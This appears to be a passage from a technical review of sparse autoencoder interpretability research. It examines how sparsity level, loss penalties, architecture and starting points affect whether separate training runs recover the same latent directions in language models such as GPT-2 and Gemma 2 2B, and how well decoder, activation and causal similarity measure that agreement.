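In the paper's language model experiments, which used SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, c_dec rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. At about the same L0, the SAEs did best on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks in which a classifier has to detect a property from a few latents. The paper puts the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at around 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs it surveyed have an L0 below 100.

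The agreement with an independent benchmark makes this more convincing than the toy results alone, but c_dec doesn't determine L0 precisely. In layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, and the paper recommends it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. There may be no single correct L0 for all latents, since at an L0 of 750 some latents in Gemma seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. The measure also assumes that true features are close to perpendicular. If a model represents related concepts at small angles, the correct dictionary need not have the lowest c_dec.

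### Features that need several latents

The features so far have all been single directions. When a feature fills a plane or a larger subspace, a sparsity penalty can favor more latents than the subspace has dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for the L1 penalty.

Suppose a feature's activations have length t and point in every direction of a plane, and the autoencoder starts with an east latent and a north latent. The loss on each activation is half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the theorem assumes the best possible coefficients for each activation. Because of the penalty, the best coefficients for an activation towards the northeast are each λ too low, so its reconstruction falls short by λ in both directions. Adding a northeast latent that fires with a small strength a reduces the error term by about √2 λa and increases the penalty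 by λa, so the loss falls.

The same argument works for nearly any direction. If the added latent has coordinates c₁, …, c_d along d perpendicular latents that span the feature's subspace, the average loss falls by at least

(λ²/2) · (|c₁| + … + |c_d| − 1)² · p

Here p is the share of activations on which all d original latents fire and have the same signs as the new latent's nonzero coordinates. The bracket is positive for every unit direction except the original ones and their opposites, and λ must be smaller than t/√d. An L1 penalty therefore favors extra latents even though the original ones already span the subspace.

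The theorem doesn't say how many latents an SAE will spend on one feature, or that they will be nearly parallel. It also doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no penalty. For these, Dalili and Mahdavi offer a counting argument. If at most k latents can fire for a feature with d dimensions, and k is smaller than d, the number of latents needed to keep every error below ε is at least

C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

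where C doesn't depend on ε. In a plane with one active latent and activations of length one, an error below 0.1 takes 16 directions, even if coefficients can be negative. An error below 0.01 takes nearly 160. If two latents can fire, two directions are enough for no error at all.

One test of sparsity used synthetic features with known subspaces. The measure was the number of TopK latents that made up 90% of the squared length of all contributions to a feature's subspace. When L0 fell from 64 to 32, this number rose from about 32 to about 647 for 16-dimensional features but stayed near 8 for four-dimensional features. Reconstruction also got worse, so the extra latents didn't make up for the tighter limit.

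In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) describe latents that do become nearly parallel. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points on a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to dozens, and each latent fired on a shorter arc. If 24 latents are evenly spaced, neighbors are 15 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.97.

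But when the distance of the points from the center varied, the SAEs stopped dividing the circle so finely and the loss leveled off early. The reason may be that the encoder fires a latent when a weighted sum passes a cutoff, so a long activation at a wide angle can trigger a latent meant for short activations at a narrow angle. Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem assumes the best coefficients, so it avoids this difficulty. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case real models resemble.

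Splitting doesn't lower subspace alignment with the feature, since all the latents stay inside its subspace. It can also make individual latents match more closely across runs. If two runs each divide a circle among 24 evenly spaced latents, every latent has a neighbor in the other run within 7.5 degrees, with a cosine of at least 0.99, even though the placement of the arcs in each run is arbitrary.

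Latents that divide up a frequently occurring circle aren't available for rare concepts. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, most of the dictionary went to a single feature on which extra latents kept reducing the loss, and an SAE with 100 million latents captured only 3 million features. The directions of the missing features could then lie outside the learned subspace, which would reduce recovery over the whole model.

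### Better reconstruction with less agreement

If a tight limit on L0 leads to wrong latents, one might expect runs to agree more as the limit loosens. Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite for TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Their comparison also includes BatchTopK SAEs, HierarchicalTopK SAEs (one dictionary that training optimizes for several values of k at once) and JumpReLU SAEs (where each latent learns its own cutoff). All have 16,384 latents:

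| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable latents (%) | Stable latents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3 | 81.0 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6 | 76.4 |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3 | 61.9 |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0 | 56.0 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8 | 52.2 |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8 | 49.9 |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7 | 52.3 |
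| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8 | 71.6 |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9 | 62.4 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4 | 62.0 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8 | 60.2 |

As k rose from 32 to 80, reconstruction improved, but the share of unstable latents more than doubled. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit on active latents reduces the random seed's influence. They also see a trade-off between stability and reconstruction across SAE types.

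Worse reconstruction doesn't fully account for the stability of the L1 SAEs. The L1 SAE with 91 active latents explains almost as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32, but has about a tenth as many unstable latents. JumpReLU SAEs also show little of the trade-off. As their explained variance rose from 0.841 to 0.902, the share of stable latents fell by only about two percentage points, and the share of unstable latents fell slightly. At 0.902, the TopK SAE has three times as many unstable latents as the JumpReLU SAE. So better reconstruction doesn't have to reduce agreement between runs, and the way an SAE enforces sparsity matters at least as much as how well it reconstructs.

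The percentages count matching directions, not shared subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues' evidence that unstable latents occupy similar subspaces across runs comes from their main setting (k = 64), so we can't tell from it whether the additional unstable latents at k = 80 also occupy a shared subspace.

### Agreement and recovery can move in opposite directions

The worked example shows the same main pattern as the table. With k = 1, the only pair of latents that gives zero error is f₁ and the mixed latent, so any two runs that reach zero error agree perfectly, but neither has a latent along f₂. With k = 2, many pairs give zero error. One run might learn east and north, and another northeast and a direction 50 degrees south of east. The best cosines between these two runs are 0.71 and 0.64. Agreement is lower than with k = 1, but the true dictionary is now one of the solutions. The subspace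 alignment between runs is 1 for both values of k, because every solution spans the plane.

An L1 penalty restores agreement between runs. Before weighting, the average penalty is 1.5 for the true dictionary and 1.21 for f₁ and the mixed latent, because the mixed latent can reconstruct f₁ + f₂ by itself with a coefficient of 1.41, while the true dictionary needs two coefficients of 1. No other pair of latents achieves zero error with a penalty this low. L1 runs that find the best solution therefore agree with each other, but they all learn the mixed latent instead of f₂.

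This is only an analogy for GPT-2, whose true L0 is unknown. If the true L0 of layer 7 is above 80, the SAEs with k = 32 may agree more because they make the same errors, and raising k brings them closer to the true directions. If it is below 32, raising k may worsen both agreement and recovery. *Sparse but Wrong* estimates a true L0 of around 200 for Gemma 2 2B, which makes the first possibility plausible, but that model is much larger than GPT-2.

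A study of physics networks offers a sweep with an outside reference. *PhysSAE* applies SAEs to small neural networks that learn to solve differential equations. It measures "alignment" as the correlation between a latent's activation at each point in space and time and a physical quantity at that point, such as the steepness of a wave. The physical quantities come from separate solutions of the equation, so they don't depend on the network. For each quantity, the study takes the latent with the strongest correlation and then averages over quantities. On the Burgers equation, which describes how waves steepen into shocks, an increasing L1 penalty gave these results:

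| Penalty weight | Active latents | Reconstruction error | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 260 | 0.041 | 0.916 |
| 0.001 | 255 | 0.040 | 0.918 |
| 0.01 | 208 | 0.049 | 0.941 |
| 0.02 | 149 | 0.070 | 0.964 |
| 0.1 | 75 | 0.120 | 0.935 |
| 0.3 | 35 | 0.234 | 0.916 |

According to the paper's text, alignment stays high until reconstruction collapses at very high sparsity. Its figures are more favorable, with the same correlation at the worst reconstruction as at the densest setting. Correlation with the physics is highest at a middle level of sparsity, where the reconstruction error is already well above its minimum.

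Although each run had latents that tracked the physical quantities well, most decoder directions differed between runs. At the penalty weight of 0.02 that *PhysSAE* uses for its main results, one-to-one matching between seeds gave an average cosine of 0.353 over six equations, and only 1.5% of latents had a cosine above 0.7. Random dictionaries of the same size would have an average best cosine of about 0.26.

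The high correlations are partly due to choosing the best of 512 latents for each quantity. With 128 latents and the same penalty weight, the average correlation on the Burgers equation was 0.855. The sweep also covers only one equation and measures when latents fire, not where their decoder directions point. Still, it shows that a score against an outside reference can stay nearly constant while reconstruction error grows almost sixfold.

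### Which settings to vary

Training several seeds at each of a wide range of L0 values, and scoring them against each other and against an independent reference, would test whether runs agree at low L0 because they share an error. For Gemma 2 2B, the range should extend well past 200. A subspace from distributed alignment search would be a good reference if it covers a single variable, because a direction that mixes that variable with others would then lie partly outside it. If the runs agree less as L0 rises but match the reference better, their agreement at low L0 was partly on wrong directions. If both scores fall, the higher L0 has only allowed a wider range of solutions.

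A low recovery score can also mean that the dictionary is too small, so its size and L0 need to be varied separately. In the worked example, going from one latent to two at k = 1 lowers the error from 0.191 to zero without producing a latent along f₂. Allowing two active latents makes that latent possible but doesn't favor it, because f₂ never occurs alone. Only different data can settle this case. If some activations contain f₂ alone, two latents that reconstruct everything with nonnegative coefficients must enclose both east and north, and the true dictionary has the lowest L1 penalty of any such pair.

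Comparisons between SAE types should match explained variance as well as L0. At an L0 of about 60, the L1 SAE in Gerasimov and colleagues' table leaves about 1.5 times as much variance unexplained as the TopK SAE.

Testing whether the latents that become unstable at higher k still share a subspace requires measuring the captured share between runs at each k. The group of unstable latents grows from about 870 at k = 32 to about 1,930 at k = 80, and this growth alone would change its singular values. Sampling the same number of unstable latents at each k and fixing the rank r would keep the scores comparable.

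## Training choices that make runs agree more, and what they cost

A researcher whose runs disagree can train for longer, combine several runs, or change the loss or the architecture. Most of these remedies make some group of latents agree more, but their drawbacks differ widely. In one case, the agreement came from giving every run the same starting point.

### Longer training and pooled runs

More training data helps only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their standard GPT-2 SAEs on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell early on, then leveled off near 8%. It was between 8% and 10% at a billion tokens, so the last tenfold increase in data lowered it by at most two percentage points. The share of stable latents kept rising, but more and more slowly.

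Another option is to train several SAEs and keep the latents that reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues pool the latents from all the runs, skipping any whose decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with a latent already in the pool. They then estimate how often each pooled latent reappears in the source runs, build a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappear most often, and train it for about 2 million tokens. Four source runs were enough to fill most of the new dictionary with latents that reappear often, and its explained variance ended close to that of an ordinary SAE. A dictionary of the latents that reappeared least often did worse than a randomly initialized SAE given the same brief training.

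They also compared the pooled SAE with a standard one on SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs:

| Test | What it measures | Standard | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a single latent detects a property | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| AutoInterp | How well a written explanation predicts when a latent fires | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Spurious correlation removal | How well removing 20 latents removes a misleading signal | 0.269 | 0.258 |
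| Targeted probe perturbation | How precisely removing 20 latents affects one concept | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The pooled SAE did slightly better on tests of what latents detect and worse on tests of what happens when latents are removed. The largest change was a 16% drop in targeted probe perturbation.

Even the brief training undid part of the selection. In the example Gerasimov and colleagues plot, every selected latent had a reappearance rate of about 0.3 or more before training, and some had lower rates afterwards. They take this as a sign that directions with low reappearance rates can be useful for reconstruction. That makes sense if unstable latents occupy a shared subspace, because the new SAE still has to reconstruct the activity in that subspace when those latents are left out of the pool.

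High reappearance rates in a pooled SAE result partly from how the latents were selected, so they are weak evidence that the latents are correct. Pooling also keeps any error that the source runs share, such as mixed latents caused by a low L0.

Pooling can add relatively little compute, because all the runs can use the same activations. Dalili and Mahdavi found that producing activations from Mistral 7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, took roughly 25 times as long as training their SAE on them. At that ratio, if one run takes 26 hours (25 to produce the activations and 1 to train the SAE), ten runs on the same activations take 35 hours, while one run on ten times the data takes 260. The advantage would be smaller for a model like GPT-2, which produces activations much faster.

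### Penalizing strong activations

An average over the whole dictionary can hide poor agreement between runs on the most important latents. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much setting each one to zero raises the language model's prediction error. In seven of ten models, the top 50 latents had matches in other runs less often than the dictionary as a whole. In the five worst cases, 5–11% of the top 50 had a match, compared with 47–63% of all latents.

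This happens because a group of partly aligned latents together rebuilds the dominant direction, and their sideways components cancel. Removing one latent upsets that cancellation, which makes the latent look important. In four of the models, removing only the sideways part of a top-50 latent's contribution caused 88–100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent.

A partly aligned latent also has to fire more strongly than an aligned one to contribute the same amount along the dominant direction. At 75 degrees from that direction, its coefficient must be 3.9 times as large. An L1 penalty penalizes large coefficients, but TopK does not. The table shows the percentage of the top 50 latents that have a match in another run, for five of the models. It includes Gated SAEs, which learn separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

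| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.4% | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |

The Gated figure for Qwen is unreliable because one of its runs diverged. SAEs with an L1 penalty scored at least 95% in every model tested. In Gemma 2 2B, where the dominant direction carries less of the variance, every type of SAE scored high.

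Adding a penalty on the coefficients to the other SAE types removes most of the disagreement between runs. For TopK SAEs on GPT-2, it raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. For Gated SAEs on GPT-2, the share rose from 11% to 98%. Their reconstruction error also fell, from 0.157 to 0.146, probably in part because L0 rose from 56.8 to 59.9.

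The Gated SAE results also show that the new penalty has to act on the parameters that set only how strongly latents fire. The usual sparsity penalty affects whether latents fire and doesn't act on these parameters. When Delisle and Tan applied a weaker version of the new penalty to these parameters only, 89% of the top 50 had a match. When the penalty acted only on the encoder weights shared by the part that determines whether latents fire and the part that sets their strength, 10% did.

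This is a large gain with almost no downside, but the penalty doesn't work quite as the argument suggests. If it simply favored one aligned latent over several partly aligned ones, the partly aligned latents should disappear. In the TopK SAEs, their number instead rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. However, 72% of them now had a match, compared with 3% before. A shared dominant direction doesn't fully explain this agreement. After Delisle and Tan removed that direction from both members of each matched pair, the penalty still raised the average cosine between the remainders from 0.165 to 0.831.

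Starting one latent along the dominant direction, without changing the loss, raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 5.5% to 68% and reduced the median number of partly aligned latents from 65 to one. It also increased the error outside the dominant direction from 0.149 to 0.165.

### Removing or reweighting directions

One can also remove the dominant direction from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error in the rest of the activation fell in every model, by 0.8% to 33.9%. Part of that improvement comes from the extra coefficient for the removed direction. When Delisle and Tan allowed one fewer latent to compensate, they kept 68–80% of the improvement in three models and nearly all of it in Qwen.

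Leaving the partly aligned latents out of an existing SAE's ranking works about as well and requires no retraining. Between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 latents then had a match. But neither method makes the whole dictionary reproducible. The match rate over all latents stayed between 44% and 68%, so these methods mainly help researchers who study the highest-ranked latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues tried a more general change to the loss. Unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, so they may lie in directions where activations vary little and the ordinary squared error hardly counts mistakes. Write r = ĥ − h for the error and Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. The reweighted loss is

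rᵀ (Σ + λI)^(−α) r

where λ is a constant that keeps the weights from becoming too large. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary squared error, and raising it towards 1 gives more weight to directions with low variance. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. Missing a tenth of the variance costs 10 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second when α is 0, but about 0.1 in each when α is 1 and λ is small.

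Raising α reduced the share of unstable latents in TopK SAEs but substantially lowered explained variance. Part of this drop comes from the measure itself, because explained variance also weights each direction by its variance. On Qwen, Delisle and Tan compared removing the dominant direction with reweighting all directions by whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary about equally in every direction. Whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times its usual value but lowered the error outside the dominant direction by 39.4%. Removing the dominant direction lowered that error by 37.6% and also reduced the total error. Removal therefore seems the better choice when a single direction dominates.

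### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Aligned training, the method of Brzozowski and Chung, changes the encoder. Let u be a latent's decoder column and a an unconstrained vector of trainable weights. The latent's encoder weights are

w = a + ((1 − a · u) / ‖u‖²) u

which makes w · u equal to 1. If the activation moves by t times u, the latent's input to the cutoff then rises by exactly t, so the encoder measures the same amount that the decoder adds. The motivation is an SAE with one latent and no offsets, which can reconstruct an activation perfectly only if w · u = 1.

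Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs on 50 million tokens from Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. At the same L0, aligned SAEs reconstructed better than standard ones for every dictionary size and penalty they tried. With 4,096 latents and an L1 penalty, about 20% of latents were dead in standard SAEs, compared with close to zero in aligned ones. Two aligned TopK runs on Gemma with 65,000 latents were also closer to each other throughout training than two standard runs were.

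Aligned SAEs lose little performance on these tests. When used to remove a misleading signal from a classifier, such as gender from a prediction of someone's profession, they did better than standard SAEs on Pythia at every sparsity level. On Gemma, standard SAEs did slightly better up to an L0 of about 110 and worse above that.

It's less clear why the runs agree more. Brzozowski and Chung attribute this to the constraint leaving fewer solutions for training to reach. But on Gemma it removes only one of the 2,304 degrees of freedom in each latent's encoder weights, so the encoder remains almost entirely free. The drop in dead latents may account for part of the gain. Suppose a fifth of the latents are dead and have an average best cosine of 0.1 with another run, while the live ones average 0.75. The average over all latents is 0.62, and it would rise to 0.75 if the dead latents became typical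 live ones, even if the original live latents agreed no better.

Comparing only live latents would test this. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* filters out latents whose encoder weights and decoder direction have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less. The latents in its SAEs fall into two clearly separate groups on this measure, so the exact cutoff hardly matters.

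### Ordering latents and merging duplicates

Ordering the latents, as Talukder and colleagues did in linear autoencoders, removes some of the freedom to choose different axes, because the first latent has to reconstruct as much as it can alone. Suppose activations vary in a plane, with variance 4 towards the east and 1 towards the north, and coefficients can be negative. Any two perpendicular latents in the plane can reconstruct the activations exactly. But a single latent leaves an error of 1 if it points east, 2.5 if northeast and 4 if north, so the first latent has to point east.

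Gerasimov and colleagues cite *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) as evidence that ordering latents makes runs more consistent. How much this worsens reconstruction seems to depend on the setup. Matryoshka SAEs order latents more coarsely, in a few nested groups. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several SAE types on Gemma 2 2B and found that only the Matryoshka SAEs' reconstructions hurt the language model's predictions. In Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison on GPT-2, however, Matryoshka SAEs preserved 99.6% of the model's predictive performance, the same as TopK SAEs.

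Jin and colleagues' own method, C²R, trains for consistency, but between the inputs in a batch rather than between runs. For each latent i, it finds the latent j in the same dictionary with the closest decoder direction and adds a penalty proportional to

ρ² (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

Here ρ is the cosine between the two decoder directions, or zero if the cosine is negative, and ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared coefficients over the batch. Suppose a concept appears with strength 1 on 100 inputs. If one latent is active on all of them, it contributes √100 = 10. If two nearly parallel latents are active on 50 each, they contribute 7.1 each, or 14.1 together. An L1 penalty would be 100 either way, so it doesn't discourage the split.

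On Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents, C²R reduced both absorption and concept splitting compared with the BatchTopK SAEs it builds on. Reconstruction was unaffected until Jin and colleagues raised the penalty weight from 5 to 10. Applying the penalty to all pairs of latents, instead of only nearest neighbors, reduced absorption further but made reconstruction much worse.

They also trained five seeds and got similar absorption scores from each, but two runs can learn different latents and still have the same absorption score. In the earlier example where activations are either f₁ (east) or f₁ + f₂ (northeast), the C²R penalty is zero for the true dictionary and positive for f₁ with the mixed latent, which reverses their order under L1. But the penalty is also zero for two latents that point 20 degrees south of east and 70 degrees north of east, which reconstruct both activations just as well.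 C²R therefore rules out some wrong dictionaries but doesn't determine which of the remaining dictionaries a run will learn.

### Learning blocks of directions

If the choice of axes within a subspace is arbitrary, an SAE could learn the subspace and leave the axes unspecified. The Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) of Dalili and Mahdavi groups its decoder directions into blocks. Block k has an encoder Eₖ and a decoder Dₖ. For each input h, only the s blocks with the largest ‖Eₖ h‖ are active, and each active block adds Dₖ Eₖ h to the reconstruction. Coefficients within a block can be negative. Training also penalizes the sum of the singular values of Dₖ Eₖ, which discourages a block from using more dimensions than it needs.

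As in a linear autoencoder, rotating a block's encoder and decoder together doesn't change the reconstruction. The product Dₖ Eₖ and the length ‖Eₖ h‖ stay the same, so the same blocks are active and the penalty is also unchanged. Matching individual directions across runs would therefore be misleading. If a block has six perpendicular directions, a random rotation leaves only about 24% of them with a cosine of at least 0.7 to one of the originals.

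Subspace alignment gives the rotated block a perfect score, and its chance level for six-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768-dimensional space is 0.008. The order of the blocks is also arbitrary, so one would compute the alignment between every block in one run and every block in the other, then pair the blocks one to one.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, in an idealized case, the product Dₖ Eₖ is unique apart from which block contains it when training reaches the best possible solution. The idealized case has one feature, whose activations are spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace. It also assumes that one block is active at a time, each block has enough dimensions, and the penalty isn't too strong. Even when the product is unique, Dₖ and Eₖ can differ between runs by a rotation within the block. The theorem doesn't cover activations that contain many features at once, so two real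 SASA runs could still disagree.

They could do so by grouping features differently, for example. A single block in Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 SAE responds to days, months, years and seasons. Another run might put days in one block and months in another, and each would then align only partly with the original block. Blocks can also have more dimensions than they need. In a test on synthetic data, the penalty lowered the effective rank of blocks matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, when 1 would have been enough. Comparing only the leading singular directions of Dₖ Eₖ would be safer than comparing whole blocks.

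On GPT-2, SASA with 4,096 blocks of six directions, 20 blocks of which were active, was compared with standard SAEs that had the same number of directions and 120 active latents. SASA's rate of full absorption for first letters was 8.7%, compared with at least 21.4% for the standard types. A classifier using at most six directions per group of related concepts, such as weekdays, could tell which member was present 86.2% of the time with SASA, compared with 68.9% for the best standard type. SASA's reconstructions were worse, preserving 98.7% of the model's predictive performance instead of 99.6–99.7%. Written explanations also predicted the activity of blocks less well than that of latents (83.2% compared with 86.3–88.4%), perhaps because a block with several related meanings is harder to describe.

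### Agreement that comes from the starting point

Archetypal SAEs tie decoder directions to the data by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of typical activations, with no negative weights. K-means clustering finds these typical activations. A relaxed version allows small deviations from the averages. In the paper that introduced the method, its runs agreed more than those of standard SAEs.

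Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace this agreement to the starting point. The clustering gave every run the same typical activations, and each decoder direction began as one of them, so the runs had identical decoders before training started. They then gave standard TopK SAEs the same start. The distances below are one minus the average cosine after one-to-one matching, for photos of rabbits in the image model DINOv2 and for text in Pythia 160M:

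| Training | Distance, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Explained variance, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Standard, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

When runs shared a starting point, standard SAEs agreed more than archetypal ones and reconstructed better, so the archetypal constraint isn't needed for the agreement. The distances between runs also mean different things depending on the start, because runs with random starts began far apart and moved closer, while runs with a shared start began at zero distance and drifted apart.

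The most direct test was to give archetypal SAEs random starts. On Pythia, the average distance between nearest latents fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while standard SAEs reached 0.17. The constraint was meant to make runs converge, but it slowed their convergence. These experiments used one layer of one language model and one class of photos, with default settings, so archetypal SAEs might do better elsewhere. But Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from them on text either.

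A large average activation can make agreement look even higher. If the activations are far from the origin, typical activations all point roughly towards their mean, so they have high cosines with one another. In Pythia, the average cosine between them was 0.362, and it dropped to 0.002 once Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean. Subtracting the mean before clustering prevents this inflation.

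### Checking whether agreement is forced

A constraint can make runs agree perfectly even if the data has no influence on the directions. For example, if every run used the same 16,384 random decoder directions and trained only the encoder, direction matching and subspace alignment would both give a score of 1, but the directions would contain no information about the model's features.

Brzozowski and Chung recommend starting the runs from different decoders and measuring the distance between the decoders before and during training. If the distance is already small before training, the final score mostly reflects the setup. A distance that falls during training is better evidence that the agreement comes from the data, though a strong enough constraint could also make the runs converge whatever the data.

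We can detect that by training the same SAEs on data without sparse features. Li trains five SAEs on random Gaussian vectors that match a layer's activations in number and covariance. If a remedy raises agreement as much on the Gaussian data as on the real data, the gain comes from the constraint or the covariance. Li also includes SAEs with random decoders, which show how well latents match when the decoder has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 with random weights is another such control.

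Neither control would detect a remedy that makes every run learn the same wrong mixture of real features. A test that could detect this needs planted features that tend to occur together, as real concepts do, and it must measure whether runs recover those features as well as whether they agree. The L1 penalty would fail this test in the example with f₁ and f₂.

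## What an alignment score shows about an interpretability method

Suppose several SAE runs agree, and neither a shared starting point nor a constraint on the decoder explains it. We can conclude that SAEs find what the model uses only if the agreement reflects something the model has learned and the shared directions affect what the model does.

### Good explanations of a random network

Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no stable latents when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. So whether SAEs produce stable latents depends on the activations they are trained on.

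Automatic explanations would not have revealed the difference between the trained and the random network. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model explain each latent from 15 passages and then use the explanation to predict whether the latent fires in 14 others. The latent's detection score is the share of correct predictions. SAEs trained on the random network could also get high detection scores, probably because even a random network's activations depend on the current word. A latent can therefore fire reliably on one word. An explanation that names that word will be accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned.

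Within the trained model, explanations carry some information about stability, but a good explanation can't replace the comparison between runs. Perfect detection scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones. After seeing 100 labeled explanations, GPT-5 classified 100 other latents as stable or unstable from their explanations alone, with 88% accuracy.

The random-network control used direction matches, so subspace alignment needs its own control. A random network's activations may still vary more in some directions than in others. Two groups of latents could then share those directions and score well above chance, even if no individual latent reappeared.

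### What GPT-2 loses without its stable latents

To test how much the stable latents matter to the model, Gerasimov and colleagues removed either N stable latents or 4N unstable ones, chosen at random, and repeated each draw ten times. They removed four times as many unstable latents because those are less active. This more than corrects for the difference, since a stable latent fires only about 2.4 times as often as an unstable one.

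Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance, while removing far fewer stable ones lowered it substantially. Gerasimov and colleagues then replaced the original activation in GPT-2 with the reduced reconstruction and measured how well the model predicted the next token. Removing many unstable latents made the predictions modestly worse, and removing far fewer stable ones made them much worse. The researchers ran this test with and without rescaling the reduced reconstruction to its original length, since a shorter activation could itself disturb the model.

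This is good evidence that stable latents, as a group, carry information the model uses. It is weaker evidence about any one latent, because the test averages over all tokens, which hides the effect of rare latents. If removing a latent raised the prediction error by 0.5 on the 0.18% of tokens where it fires, the average would rise by only 0.0009, even though the latent might be essential for those tokens.

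Random draws also tend to miss exceptional latents, such as the top-ranked ones that reappeared less often than average in most of Delisle and Tan's models. A large effect from removing a latent doesn't show that the latent has the right direction. In the earlier example, runs agree on a latent that mixes f₁ and f₂, although the model's own feature is f₂, and removing that latent would still do damage.

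### Same direction, different behavior

A decoder direction doesn't determine when a latent fires or what the model does with its contribution. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, therefore separate three kinds of similarity between latents i and j. Decoder similarity is the usual cosine. Activation similarity compares how strongly the latents fire on the same inputs:

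activation similarity = (average of zᵢ zⱼ) / √((average of zᵢ²) · (average of zⱼ²))

Causal similarity compares their effects on the model's output. If F(h) is the output for activation h, removing latent i's contribution changes the output by

eᵢ = F(h − zᵢ dᵢ) − F(h)

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction. The causal similarity is

causal similarity = (average of eᵢ · eⱼ) / √((average of ‖eᵢ‖²) · (average of ‖eⱼ‖²))

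Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can vary independently, even when the reconstruction is exact. Suppose all activations lie along one direction g, with different strengths. One latent fires on strengths up to 2, another fires on strengths above 2, and both have decoder direction g. Their decoder similarity is 1, but they never fire on the same input, so their activation similarity is 0. Now suppose every activation is a multiple of g₁ + g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. One latent has decoder direction g₁, another has g₂, and they always fire together with equal strength. Their activation similarity is 1 and their decoder similarity is 0.

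The first example is idealized because a standard encoder can't switch a latent off as its input grows, but it can produce the same result if another direction marks the context. Suppose each activation contains some amount of east, plus one unit of either north or up. One latent can fire for east only when north is present, and another only when up is present, while both add east to the reconstruction. If run A learns the first latent and run B learns the second, the latents' decoder directions match perfectly, but a researcher who reads the passages where they fire will give them different labels.

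The effect on the output can diverge from the decoder direction too. Suppose that small changes to the activation affect the output linearly, through the same matrix J for every input. Suvorikova and colleagues show that in this case

causal similarity = activation similarity · cos(J dᵢ, J dⱼ)

Latents that never fire together then have no causal similarity, however close their directions are. J can also change the angle between two directions. Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose u has no effect on the output, so that J u = 0. Latents along u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v have a cosine of 0.98, which is a match at any ordinary threshold, but their effects on the output are opposite.

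In the same example, a subspace that contains u but not v captures 99% of each latent's squared length but none of its effect. In a real language model, J differs from input to input, and the proof doesn't show how often such cases occur. But it does show that a score calculated from decoder directions can't by itself support a claim about what the model uses.

### Counting latents by their energy

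The captured share gives every latent the same weight, however often it fires. Suvorikova and colleagues instead weight each latent by its energy, which is its average squared coefficient. They compare whole dictionaries with optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement.

The weights in each dictionary add up to 1. A transport plan P specifies how much weight Pᵢⱼ moves from latent i in run A to latent j in run B. Each latent in A has to send out exactly its own weight, and each latent in B has to receive exactly its own. Moving a unit of weight costs

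cᵢⱼ = 2 − 2 · (activation similarity of i and j)

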